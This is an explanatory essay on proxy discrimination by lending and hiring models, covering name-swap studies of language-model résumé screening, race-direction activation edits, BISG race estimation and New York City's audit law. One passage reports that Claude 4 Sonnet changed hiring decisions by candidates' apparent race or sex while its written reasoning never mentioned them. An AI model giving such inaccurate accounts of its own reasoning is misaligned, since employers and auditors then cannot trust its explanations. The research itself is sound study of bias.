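Suppose a lender holds a set of yes-or-no facts about its applicants, such as whether they bank with a particular company. Each fact is true of 60% of group A and 40% of group B, and the groups are the same size. If the facts are independent of one another within each group, the odds that an applicant belongs to A are

$$\frac{P(A \mid x_1,\dots,x_n)}{P(B \mid x_1,\dots,x_n)} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(x_i \mid A)}{P(x_i \mid B)}$$

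Each answer typical of A multiplies the odds that an applicant belongs to A by 1.5, and each answer typical of B divides them by 1.5. An applicant with 15 answers typical of A and 10 typical of B is therefore about 7.6 times as likely to belong to A as to B.

| Number of facts | How often the best guess about someone's group is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 5 | 68% |
| 25 | 85% |
| 101 | 98% |

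Accuracy rises more slowly in real data than in the table because some clues overlap. Postcode and income, for instance, carry some of the same information. But some real clues are much stronger than 60 to 40, and a model may have hundreds or thousands of them.

A model can learn to infer race without being programmed to do so. Swisher's *Classifying and Countering AI Proxy Discrimination* gives the example of a hiring tool that scores applicants on features such as commuting distance, word choice and gaps in employment. Training rewards any combination of features that predicts the outcome. If race predicts the outcome for reasons missing from the data, a combination that separates the races will predict it too.

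Race and gender are especially hard to remove from text. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues obtained real applications from 801 people seeking teaching jobs in a large Texas school district. They removed names, pronouns and other obvious signs of race and gender, but found that language models could still infer both accurately. The wording itself may reveal them. *Gender differences in resume language and gender gaps in salary expectations* cites evidence that employers may infer gender from other signals when a résumé has no name.

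Removing the names also had little effect on the impact ratios in the Texas data. This is only limited evidence that the models reconstructed race and used it, because the names may never have mattered much and the differences may have come from the applicants' qualifications.

In 2024 Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave language models passages in African American English and in standard American English, without mentioning anyone's race, and asked for judgments about the writers. The models matched the writers of African American English with less prestigious jobs and were more likely to convict them of crimes. They described Black people favourably when asked about them directly. The newest model tested was GPT-4, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. But checking a model's list of inputs would not have revealed the problem in any model that reads what applicants write.

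### One fact with two meanings

A blind model can also misjudge risk when its inputs don't reveal who belongs to which group. Suppose that 30% of men with a gap in their employment default on their loans, compared with 10% of women with a gap, perhaps because more of the women had stopped work to raise children and more of the men had lost their jobs. If equal numbers of men and women have gaps, a model with no information about sex will predict a 20% risk for all of them, overstating the women's risk and understating the men's.

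Now suppose there are 1,000 applicants of each sex, everyone without a gap has a 10% risk, and the lender rejects anyone whose predicted risk is above 12%.

| | Equal numbers have gaps | More women have gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Men with a gap | 200 | 100 |
| Women with a gap | 200 | 300 |
| Blind prediction for people with a gap | 20% | 15% |
| Men approved | 80% | 90% |
| Women approved | 80% | 70% |
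| Impact ratio for women | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Rejected women who would have repaid | 180 of 200 | 270 of 300 |

In the first case, an auditor who compares approval rates will find nothing wrong, although the lender is turning away 180 women who would have repaid. In the second, the same mistake also produces a disparity large enough to fail the four-fifths rule. A model given applicants' sex would have approved every woman in both cases. Better data on why people had stopped work might do the same without using sex, if the lender could get it.

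The correction described earlier, which averages the protected characteristic out of the predictions, doesn't solve this problem. In *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, Pope and Sydnor (2011) show that their method can eliminate proxy effects while predicting better than a model that drops every contentious variable, such as postcodes and credit scores. Prince and Schwarcz suggest that the law could require firms to use such models.

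In the employment gap example, the method would first estimate the true figures of 30% for men and 10% for women. It would then average them over a population that is half male and half female, and predict 20% for everyone with a gap. In the second case, the ordinary blind prediction was 15%, lower only because most people with gaps were women. The proxy effect had therefore been helping women, and removing it would hurt them by raising their prediction to 20%.

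### Evidence from courts and lenders

Yang and Dobbie examined pretrial prediction, where a score helps a judge decide whether to release a defendant before trial. They distinguish the direct effect of race, which arises when race is an input, from its proxy effects, which arise through variables such as criminal history. Leaving race out removes only the direct effect. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* reports their argument that race is so strongly correlated with other factors that withholding it will not prevent disparities and could make them worse.

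Leaving race out could make disparities worse, as with the employment gap. If police arrest Black people more readily for minor offences, a past arrest is weaker evidence that a Black defendant will reoffend. A model given defendants' race could give the arrest less weight for Black defendants, but a model without that information has to give it the same weight for everyone.

Yang and Dobbie offer two remedies. The first is to include race when estimating the model, then use the average value of race for every prediction, as Pope and Sydnor do. The second is to fit the model on white defendants only, then apply it to everyone. This stops the model from learning to use a variable as a stand-in for race, because everyone in its training data is white. But it assumes that an arrest means the same thing for Black and white defendants, which is doubtful if the police treat them differently. Both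 remedies also require using data on race to build the model, and whether the law allows that is disputed.

Talia Gillis made a similar case about lending in *The Input Fallacy* (2022). She used data on Boston mortgage applications to simulate what a lender's algorithm would do with different inputs. She argued that regulators should test what a model does to borrowers rather than check its list of inputs, because a model can recover a forbidden characteristic from permitted inputs, and forbidding more variables does not reliably help.

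Swisher proposes a test of this kind that would presume discrimination if a model's classifications share too much information with a protected characteristic. He measures this by mutual information, the number of bits that one variable reveals about another. If a lender approves 50% of white applicants and 25% of Black applicants, and the two groups are the same size, the mutual information is about 0.049 bits. If only 5% of the applicants are Black, it falls to about 0.009 bits, although the impact ratio is still 0.50. A test with a fixed threshold would therefore tend to miss disparities that affect small groups.

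The best-known evidence on actual loans comes from a 2022 study of mortgages by Robert Bartlett and colleagues. As Kim and Eisler summarise it, Latino and Black borrowers paid about five to eight basis points (0.05 to 0.08 percentage points) more than others on loans to buy a home, or roughly $150 to $240 a year on a balance of $300,000. Bartlett's team compared loans for which the lender bore little of the risk of default, so the gap is hard to attribute to credit risk. Online lenders that relied on algorithms showed similar gaps on many of these loans. One possible explanation is that lenders charge more to people who are less likely to shop around, a pattern a model can learn without data on anyone's race. Most of the loans date from the 2010s, so the figures do not describe lending today.

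More accurate models may not narrow racial gaps. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) cites 2022 research on credit by Andreas Fuster and colleagues. They found that machine learning predicted default better than older methods but increased the disparities between racial groups, because some groups gained more from the improvement than others.

### Changing only the name

Language models that screen résumés usually receive the applicant's name, because most résumés include it. Researchers test these models as they had already tested human recruiters, by submitting pairs of applications that are identical except for names that suggest different races or sexes, and comparing the responses. In 2004 Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan found that employers in Boston and Chicago called back applicants with distinctively white names about 50% more often than those with distinctively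 Black names. A later experiment, with about 83,000 applications to 108 large companies, found a callback gap of 1.6 percentage points.

Gao and colleagues ran a version of this experiment on 14 language models. They took about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs, created four pairs of candidates for each, and asked every model whether to give each candidate a phone interview. The gap depends only on pairs in which the two candidates got different answers. GPT-3.5, released in 2023, recommended interviewing only the white candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443. The difference, 510 out of 24,024 pairs, is a gap of 2.1 percentage points in favour of white names. GPT-3.5 also favoured men by 1.9 points.

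By contrast, nine of the 13 newer models, the latest from April 2026, favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and the other four showed no clear gap. Most of the 13 also favoured women, in one case by 5.8 points. Names can affect answers more often than the average gap suggests. A small model from Meta had the largest net gap in favour of Black names, at 3 points, but it gave the two candidates different answers in 15% of pairs. Some of those differences probably had nothing to do with race, since replacing one white name with another might also change an answer.

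Gao and colleagues conclude that the direction of bias reversed between the 2023 generation of models and later ones. That conclusion depends on a single old model, and other researchers got different results from GPT-3.5. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 fictitious résumés on a 100-point scale, with randomly assigned qualifications and names. Compared with white men, Black women scored 0.38 points higher and white women 0.22 points higher, while Black men scored 0.30 points lower. If an employer accepted everyone who scored 80 or more, about 35% of applicants would pass. Black women's chances of passing would be 1.7 percentage points higher than those of similar white men, and Black men's would be 1.4 points lower.

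In the Texas applications, Gaebler and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 gave moderately higher ratings to women than to men, and to Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates than to white ones. The three experiments used different résumés, instructions and rating scales, and perhaps different versions of the model.

| Experiment | Women compared with men | Black candidates compared with white ones |
|---|---|---|
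| GPT-3.5, answering yes or no | Worse | Worse |
| GPT-3.5, scoring out of 100 | Better | Black men worse than white men; Black women better than white men |
| GPT-3.5, scoring out of five | Better | Better |
| Newer models, answering yes or no | Better, or no clear gap | Better, or no clear gap |
| Three models ranking résumés | Worse | Worse |

The last row comes from research described in the University of Washington's *AI tools show biases in ranking job applicants' names* (2024). The models favoured white-associated names 85% of the time and female-associated names 11% of the time, and never favoured a Black man's name over a white man's.

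Women did better than men in most of the other experiments. *JobFair* (Wang and Wu, 2024) found that seven of ten models were biased against men in at least one industry, and that the bias was worst in health care. The results on race are much less consistent. An and colleagues later extended their experiment to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025) reports that all five favoured women and most penalised Black men. Other groups have received less attention. In *FAIRE* (2025), GPT-4o favoured Asian applicants' résumés, while Llama 3.3 penalised them more than any other group's.

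The reason many models favour women and minority candidates is unclear, but Gaebler and colleagues suggest it may be the later stages of training, when developers try to correct biases that models learned from their data. Overcorrection would still be a legal problem for an employer, because under *Griggs* employers may not favour minority groups either. A model that changes its answer when only the name changes is treating people differently because of the race or sex the name suggests.

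Human reviewers may not catch a model's bias. In a University of Washington experiment, 528 people chose between job candidates. They showed little bias when they worked without AI recommendations, but when a simulated AI system made biased recommendations, their choices mirrored its biases.

### Telling a model to ignore race

An employer might instead leave the names in and instruct the model not to discriminate. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested four versions of such an instruction. In simple tests, the instructions nearly eliminated the gaps. They then made the task more realistic by adding a company's name, location and description of its culture, or by telling the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, always in favour of Black and female candidates.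 Deleting the phrases about diversity from Meta's description of itself made little difference.

The models' explanations did not reveal the bias. Claude 4 Sonnet reversed its decision on 63 résumés when the candidate's apparent race or sex changed, but its written reasoning did not mention race or sex in any of these cases. An employer that relied on these explanations would have concluded that the model did not consider race or sex.

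Removing names from résumés did not make the models blind to race. Karvonen and Marks added membership of a college alumni group to anonymous résumés, using either historically Black colleges (Howard or Morehouse) or mostly white ones (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured the candidates from Howard and Morehouse. Derek Mobley, who went to Morehouse, alleges that Workday's tools worked against him, so the same college could help an applicant with one system and hurt him with another. College names may also suggest prestige or region, which makes this experiment harder to interpret than one that changes candidates' names.

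The researchers had more success by editing the model itself. As a language model reads, it converts the text into long lists of numbers called activations. Karvonen and Marks compared the average activations for descriptions of white people and of Black people, and used the difference to find a direction $u$ that tracks race. They then adjusted each list of numbers $v$ as follows:

$$v' = v - (\langle v,u\rangle - b)\,u$$

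Here $\langle v,u\rangle$ measures how far $v$ lies along the race direction, and $b$ is the midpoint between the two groups. The adjustment moves every candidate to that midpoint. The researchers did the same for gender. The remaining gaps were usually below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5, while scores on a general test of knowledge and reasoning fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 points. The edit also shrank the gap between the colleges, even though the researchers had found the race direction using other data. This is good evidence that the models had been inferring race from the college names.

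This hides race from the model more thoroughly than deleting an input does, but an employer needs access to the model's internal workings to do it. Finding the direction also requires examples labelled by race.

### What happens to real applicants

A name-swap experiment tests whether a model treats applications that differ only in the name differently, but it doesn't measure the disparity among actual applicants. Gaebler and colleagues point out that a system that deleted names before scoring would pass this test even if it penalised a group through other clues.

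A name-swap test and an impact ratio can show opposite disparities. Suppose a model advances everyone with an unbroken work history, which 60% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants have. If it also slightly favours Black names, so that 47% of Black applicants advance, the name-swap test would show a small bias in favour of Black applicants, but the impact ratio would be 0.78 (47% divided by 60%). So although many newer models favour Black names, Black applicants do not necessarily do better when employers use them.

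In the Texas data, the disparity depended on the rating cutoff. Among the real applicants, Black and Hispanic candidates received the top rating of five more often than white candidates did. If the district had used a cutoff of four, white candidates would have done better, and with a cutoff of three, the groups would have been nearly equal. These estimates are imprecise because the sample included only 801 people. They also can't show whether the model was biased or one group was better qualified, so the researchers also ran a name-swap experiment.

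Much larger figures come from a real hiring system. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the applications went through pymetrics, a company that assesses applicants with online games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks and speed of thought. For each job, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees from random people in its database. The games contain no overt information about race, and the company tried to remove bias from every model.

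Across all positions combined, the software recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio was therefore 0.90, which looks acceptable. But people apply for particular jobs, and Bommasani and colleagues also examined each position separately. They counted adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant after correcting for the number of positions tested. By that standard, the software had an adverse impact on Black applicants in 10.6% of positions and on Asian applicants in 5.3%. The figures for white and Hispanic applicants were below 1%.

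More than a quarter of applications from Black candidates went to the positions that disadvantaged them. If the software had recommended Black and Asian candidates for the affected positions at the same rate as the most favoured group, about 11,500 more applications from Black candidates and 29,300 more from Asian candidates would have succeeded at this stage. Pooling concealed these disparities, though it can also create a false one, as in the earlier example of two employers that used the same tool.

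Consistency also hurt some individuals. Some of the models served several employers, and pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days. Among people who applied for ten positions, 4% were recommended for none of them, which is more than would be expected if the decisions had been independent. Bommasani and colleagues found no such excess in the experiment with 108 large companies. An applicant whom one recruiter misjudges may fare better with the next, but that is less likely when the same company's software assesses every application.

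The pymetrics data are limited evidence about US law. Only 40% of applicants reported their race, and many lived outside the United States. Bommasani and colleagues did not test whether the game scores predicted performance at work, so some employers might be able to justify the disparities, but they would need more than evidence that the models could identify people who resembled their current staff.

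## Measuring disparity when race is not recorded

An auditor who wants to compare outcomes by race needs to know each person's race, which often isn't recorded. Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer (2025), in *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race*, explain that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its regulation generally bar lenders from asking applicants their race. The main exception is mortgages, where the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act allows it. A bank that makes both home and car loans may therefore know how its mortgage model affects Black applicants but not how its car-loan model does.

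The restriction has much the same rationale as a blind model, but it makes checking their own results hard for lenders. As a partial solution, lenders may invite applicants to state their race voluntarily, on the understanding that the answer will be used only to check compliance and will not affect the decision (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018, *Fairness Under Unawareness*).

Employers may ask applicants their race, but applicants can decline to answer, as most did in the pymetrics data. A vendor may know even less than the employer, because the employer can keep the answers in a separate system. Health insurers also lack race data on most of their members, partly because people fear that the answer will count against them, according to *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019).

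### Estimating race from a surname and an address

The usual substitute is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which uses a person's surname and address to estimate the probability that they belong to each racial or ethnic group. Marc Elliott and colleagues introduced it in 2009. It needs only two public tables from the US Census Bureau. One shows the racial makeup of people with each surname shared by at least 100 people. The other shows how many people of each race live in each small area, such as a census tract.

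Let $r$ be a race, $s$ a surname and $g$ a place. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives

$$P(r \mid s,g) = \frac{P(r \mid s)\,P(g \mid r,s)}{\sum_{r'} P(r' \mid s)\,P(g \mid r',s)}$$

The surname table supplies $P(r \mid s)$. The difficulty is $P(g \mid r,s)$, the chance that, say, a Black person with this particular surname lives in this particular tract, because no census table gives it. BISG assumes that once you know someone's race, their surname reveals nothing more about where they live. Then $P(g \mid r,s)$ equals $P(g \mid r)$, the share of that race's whole population who live in the tract, and

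$$P(r \mid s,g) \propto P(r \mid s)\,P(g \mid r)$$

Suppose that 60% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 40% are white. Of every 100,000 Black Americans, three live in her tract, compared with one of every 100,000 white Americans. The Black share of the population living there is three times the white share, so

$$P(\text{Black} \mid s,g) = \frac{0.6 \times 3}{0.6 \times 3 + 0.4 \times 1} = \frac{1.8}{2.2} \approx 82\%$$

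The tract may still be mostly white. In a country with roughly 40 million Black and 200 million white people, it would have about 1,200 Black and 2,000 white residents. Living there still makes the applicant more likely to be Black, because it has far more Black residents than a typical tract.

The independence assumption can fail badly for some names. Suppose many of the white people with this surname descend from a family that settled in the area, so that white people with the surname are nine times as likely to live in the tract as other white people. The correct probability would then be 1.8/(1.8 + 3.6), or 33%, but BISG would still give 82%. Fisher and colleagues report that Philip Greengard and Andrew Gelman have studied this error and proposed using voter files, which show how often names and places occur together.

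### The likeliest group or a share of each

Once an auditor has estimated the probability that each applicant belongs to each racial group, they can use one of two methods to calculate approval rates by group. The first assigns each person to their most likely group, sometimes dropping anyone whose probability is below a threshold such as 80%. The second counts each person partly in each group, so an applicant who is 82% likely to be Black and 18% likely to be white counts as 0.82 of a Black applicant and 0.18 of a white one. The two methods can produce very different estimates of the disparity.

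Chen and colleagues show this with two neighbourhoods of 100 applicants each. Group A makes up 70% of the richer neighbourhood and 30% of the poorer one, and everyone else belongs to group B. The auditor knows each applicant's neighbourhood but not their group. A lender approves everyone in the richer neighbourhood and nobody in the poorer one, so it approves 70% of A and 30% of B, a gap of 40 percentage points. Assigning each applicant to their most likely group counts everyone in the richer neighbourhood as A and everyone in the poorer one as B, which gives approval rates of 100% and 0%, a gap of 100 points. Weighting each applicant by their probability of belonging to each group gives the correct gap of 40 points.

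Weighting works here only because the lender approves A and B at the same rate within each neighbourhood. Their second lender approves 70% of A and 80% of B in the richer neighbourhood, and 20% of A and 30% of B in the poorer one. The table adds a third lender with these rates reversed, which favours A by 10 percentage points in both neighbourhoods.

| Lender | True gap in favour of A | Likeliest group | Weighting |
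|---|---|---|---|
| Treats neighbours alike | 40 points | 100 points | 40 points |
| Favours B within each neighbourhood | 10 points | 46 points | 18 points |
| Favours A within each neighbourhood | 30 points | 54 points | 22 points |

For a large sample, the error in the weighted approval rate for group $u$ is

$$-\frac{E[\mathrm{Cov}(\mathbf{1}\{A=u\},\,Y \mid Z)]}{P(A=u)}$$

Here $A$ is the person's group, $Y$ is 1 for an approval and 0 for a rejection, and $Z$ is the information the auditor used to estimate the group. The covariance is positive if members of $u$ are approved more often than other people with the same $Z$. The weighted rate for $u$ is then too low, because the method counts some of their approvals as those other people's. Weighting therefore understates the disparity when a lender favours the advantaged group over other people with the same $Z$, which is the case that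 should worry an auditor most.

Chen and colleagues also tested both methods on about 17 million mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 that included applicants' reported race. They estimated race from the census tract alone, because the public data contain no names. Assigning each applicant to the most likely group overstated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, and weighting understated them. Raising the probability threshold for assigning a group from 50% to 90% made the overstatement worse and increased the share of applicants left out from 6.5% to 63%.

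### Calculating a range

Kallus and colleagues argue that auditors should calculate the largest and smallest disparities consistent with the data instead of a single figure. Unless surname and address perfectly predict either race or the lender's decision, different disparities will fit the same data equally well, however many applicants there are.

If a share $q$ of a neighbourhood's applicants belong to group A and the lender approves a share $y$ of all applicants there, the share who both belong to A and get approved must satisfy

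$$\max(0,\;q+y-1)\;\le\;P(\text{A and approved})\;\le\;\min(q,\;y)$$

The lender that favours B approves 73 of the 100 applicants in the richer neighbourhood, where 70 applicants belong to A and 30 to B. Between 43 and 70 of those approvals went to A, because B could have received at most 30. In the poorer neighbourhood the lender approves 27 people, and anywhere from none to all of them could belong to A. Across both neighbourhoods, the lender approved between 43 and 97 of the 100 members of A, and the remaining 3 to 57 of its 100 approvals went to the 100 members of B. The gap in approval rates could be anything from 14 percentage points in B's favour to 94 in A's.

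For the lender that approves everyone in one neighbourhood and nobody in the other, the same calculation gives exactly 40 points, because the address fully determines the decision, which is rare in practice. Kallus and colleagues tried the method on a sample of 14,903 mortgage applications, using county, income or both to predict race. All the ranges contained the true gap, but they were wide, and none ruled out a gap of zero.

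These ranges would rarely help a plaintiff, who has to show that a disparity probably exists. They are more useful for checking whether a precise-looking estimate depends on an assumption nobody has defended. A range can be narrow if the data used to infer race predict it well enough. In a study of doses of the blood thinner warfarin, Kallus and colleagues had genetic data that predicted race very well, and their ranges were much narrower.

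### Trading one assumption for another

Auditors can get a single figure for the disparity by assuming that the clues to race affect the outcome only through race. Suppose this is true of surnames, and a lender approves 42% of applicants in a surname group that is 90% Black and 58% in one that is 10% Black, with everyone else white. Approvals fall by 16 points when the Black share rises by 80 points, so they would fall by 20 points if it rose from 0% to 100%. The approval rates must then be 40% for Black applicants and 60% for white applicants. If the two groups were the same size, weighting applicants by their probability of being each race would give a gap of only 12.8 points.

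Fisher and colleagues, who work for Stratyfy, a company that sells lending software, do this with an ordinary regression that uses the race probabilities in place of race. They prefer to use only surnames because addresses are more likely to affect approval directly. They also adjust the probabilities for the racial makeup of applicants at different incomes. In a partly simulated test on 2023 mortgage data from Los Angeles, the typical error in the Black-white impact ratio was 2.2 percentage points, compared with 10.6 points for weighting with standard probabilities. McCartan and Fisher (a different Fisher, at the US Treasury) developed a related method called BIRDiE. In a test on North Carolina voters, it reduced the error in estimates of racial differences in party registration by up to 84%.

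But the regression method gives the wrong answer in the case where weighting works. Suppose car dealers add 2 percentage points to everyone's interest rate in a neighbourhood that is 80% Black, and 1 point in an equally large neighbourhood that is 20% Black. Black borrowers pay 1.8 extra points on average and white borrowers 1.2, so the true gap is 0.6. Weighting gives exactly 0.6, but a regression on the neighbourhood's racial makeup gives about 1.7. An auditor has to decide whether a lender is more likely to treat neighbours alike or people of the same race alike, and cannot determine this from the lender's own data when race is missing.

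The choice of method can even reverse the direction of a measured disparity. *Imputing Race* (Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez, 2026) compared seven methods on 267,212 loans from the Paycheck Protection Program, which supported small businesses during the pandemic. The owners had reported their race, so the estimates could be checked. Every method overcounted white owners and undercounted Black owners. When used to estimate racial gaps in borrowing from online lenders, some methods exaggerated the gaps, some shrank them, and some got the direction wrong.

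BIRDiE came close to the true gaps among white, Black and Hispanic owners but did worse when the comparison included Asian owners. Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez attribute the larger error to differences among people from different Asian countries. Surnames are more specific than the category "Asian", so if one nationality used online lenders more than another, surnames would predict the outcome even among Asian owners. Newer methods were not reliably better. NamePrism, a machine-learning tool that more than 170 papers cite, came last on about half the measures. The test is somewhat unfair to methods that rely on location, because the data contained business addresses instead of home addresses.

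Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez also found that the methods best at guessing individuals' race were not always best at estimating disparities. A vendor's claim that its tool classifies 90% of people correctly is therefore poor evidence that it will measure a gap well, because the accuracy of that measurement depends on whether the other 10% have unusual outcomes.

### Ally and the regulators

BISG became controversial because of a case against Ally, a large car lender. Ally set an interest rate for each borrower according to credit risk, then let the dealer add a markup. In December 2013 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates lenders, and the Justice Department accused Ally of charging minority borrowers more. Nobody had recorded the borrowers' race, so the regulators estimated it with BISG. They concluded that Black borrowers had paid about 0.29 percentage points more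 in markup than white borrowers, Hispanic borrowers 0.20 more, and Asian and Pacific Islander borrowers 0.22 more. Ally settled for $98 million, of which $80 million was for borrowers and $18 million was a penalty.

Critics complained that the CFPB was accusing lenders without explaining how it had determined borrowers' race. The bureau responded in 2014 with a 36-page account of its method, according to Auto Finance News' *CFPB Publishes Methodology For Determining Race*. Others objected to the method itself. Kallus and colleagues cite two studies, by Arthur Baines and Marsha Courchane in 2014 and Yan Zhang in 2016, that tested such estimates on mortgages, where borrowers' race is recorded. Both found that the estimates tended to exaggerate the disparity.

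The CFPB defended BISG in *Using Publicly Available Information to Proxy for Unidentified Race and Ethnicity* (2014), saying that it correlates highly with the race people report and is more accurate than using a surname or an address alone. The bureau had checked this on mortgage applicants.

That reply shows that BISG was the best of the simple methods for estimating race, but not that the bureau's estimate of the gap was right. Mortgage applicants may also differ from people who buy cars on credit. But the critics' evidence is less damaging than it looks. The likeliest-group method typically exaggerates disparities, and Fisher and colleagues note that the bureau did not say in its report how it turned probabilities into disparities. Zhang assumed that it used them in a regression. If so, the accuracy of the estimate depends mainly on whether dealers in mostly minority areas charged everybody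 more. If they did, there would still have been a disparity, but the regression would have overstated it.

Race estimates are harder to use for compensation than for measuring an average gap. The average can be roughly right even if the estimates for many individuals are wrong, but compensation is paid to individuals. Among 100 borrowers with the 82% estimate in the earlier example, about 18 would be white.

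### Asking people, or someone who already knows

The most direct alternative is to ask people their race and keep the answers from whoever makes the decision. An employer can put the question on a separate page, store the answers where neither the recruiters nor the model can access them, and give its auditor only what the comparison needs. In 2005 the EEOC made employees' own answers about their race the preferred source for employers' workforce reports. Before that, it had told employers to judge race by appearance.

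Many people do not state their race when asked, and those who do may not be typical. Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez cite research showing that whether people report their race is related to their economic circumstances. Suppose an employer has 400 white and 400 Black applicants and advances 200 of the white applicants and 140 of the Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.70. In each group, 160 people state their race, and 80 of those white applicants and 70 of those Black applicants advance. An auditor who counts only the people who stated their race will find rates of 50% and 44% and a ratio of 0.88, so the employer would appear to satisfy the four-fifths rule.

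Self-reported race is also not always the most relevant measure, because a recruiter who discriminates acts on the race they think an applicant belongs to. Observers disagree about applicants' race too, and Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez cite evidence that mortgage lenders more often record a race different from the applicant's own answer when the lender and applicant belong to different racial groups. If the audited model receives neither a photograph nor an answer to the race question, self-reported race is usually a better choice than perceived race, since the aim is to find out what happens to the groups the statute protects.

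Another organisation sometimes already has data on the race of a lender's applicants. Researchers have linked bank records to voter files, credit scores to mortgage records, and tax data to census surveys. Six southern states record voters' self-reported race. In principle, a lender could send its decisions to an organisation that holds such data and get back only the approval rate for each racial group. The lender would never learn any individual's race, and the data holder would not need to know why the lender rejected anyone.

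This requires a data holder with wide coverage, accurate records and permission to use them. Commercial data brokers have the coverage, but the accuracy of their data is doubtful. *Assessing Disparate Impact for Machine Learning Credit Scoring Models* (2021) compared BISG with commercially available demographic data for about half of the US credit population and concluded that neither met analytical requirements.

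Each of these sources affects privacy differently. People who are asked directly know about the question and can refuse to answer. BISG requires no consent and gives people no chance to correct a mistake. Linking records can produce more accurate data, but it uses information for a purpose people may not have expected when they registered to vote. Even group totals can expose someone. If a report shows that a branch had one Black applicant and approved none, everyone who knows her learns that the branch rejected her.

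Asking people their race is clearly the best method in terms of consent. But refusals can bias the results, so a careful auditor might use people's answers where they exist, estimate the rest, and report how much the estimates change the measured disparity. Whoever makes the estimates should delete each person's estimated race probabilities afterwards, because someone else could use them to discriminate.

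### What New York City's audits measure

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires outcome audits of some hiring software. An employer that uses a covered tool to screen applicants or employees up for promotion must have an independent auditor test it every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool.

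If the tool selects people or sorts them into categories, the auditor calculates the selection rate and impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination, such as Hispanic women. If it gives scores, the auditor instead uses the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample. This measure can hide a disparity among the highest scorers. Suppose 520 of 1,000 white applicants and 480 of 1,000 Black applicants score above the median. The impact ratio is 0.92. If the employer interviews only the top 200 applicants, of whom 130 are white and 70 are Black, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.54.

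The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low one and keep using the tool. It does not cover age or disability, two of the three characteristics in Mobley's case against Workday. It also does not require a significance test, evidence that the tool predicts job performance, or a search for a less discriminatory alternative. Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. They may also pool data from several employers, which can hide disparities at individual employers, as it did with pymetrics.

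Missing answers weaken the audits further. The ratios cover only people whose race and sex are known, though the summary must state how many others were left out. The city's guidance does not allow auditors to infer missing race data, which avoids the errors of BISG but makes the audit rely entirely on people who chose to answer. If there is too little real data for a meaningful audit, the auditor may use test data, but test applicants may not resemble real ones.

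Few employers seem to publish audits. In 2024 Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audit summaries from 18 of them. The other 373 did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer is breaking the law, has no such tool, or believes its recruiters have the final say.

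In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the city agency that enforces the law, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, and judged its enforcement ineffective. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in two years. When the comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline, operators sent three-quarters of the calls about hiring tools to the wrong place. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one apparent violation, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 at the same companies.

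Relying on complaints is a poor way to enforce this law. Applicants can't complain about a tool if they don't know an employer used it, and the employers most likely to be breaking the law are those that haven't told them. An employer with a bad ratio also has a reason not to publish it, since it could help a plaintiff begin a disparate impact claim. The law's fines, which start at up to $500 for a first violation, may seem small compared with that risk.

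### The end of federal workforce reports

Until December 2026, federal regulators had their own source of data on workers' race. From 1966, private employers with at least 100 workers had to send the EEOC an annual form, the EEO-1, counting their employees by race, ethnicity and sex in each type of job. The form typically covered about 73,000 employers and more than 50 million workers (Savage and Olson, 2026, *Federal civil rights agency votes to scrap 60-year-old workforce diversity reporting rule*).

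The reports mainly helped investigators decide where to look. They could not replace an outcome audit because they counted people who already had jobs, so nobody could use them to calculate a selection rate or tell which hiring tool had caused a disparity.

The EEOC voted 2–1 in July 2026 to propose ending the requirement that employers report data on workers' race and sex, and voted 2–1 again on 8 December to make the change final. According to Claims Journal's *Agency Ends Requirement for Employers to Report Data on Worker Race, Sex* (2026), the rule also ends similar reports from unions, public schools, and state and local governments. California, Illinois and Massachusetts still have their own reporting requirements.

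The EEOC's main argument is that the reports encourage employers to discriminate to improve their numbers. Critics say the same of disparate impact law. In NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026), Andrea Lucas, the agency's Republican chair, said that only a company's lawyers and human resources staff should see such information about its employees. She contends that after the murder of George Floyd in 2020, companies published their figures, began to hire and promote by race or sex, and sometimes paid managers for meeting diversity targets.

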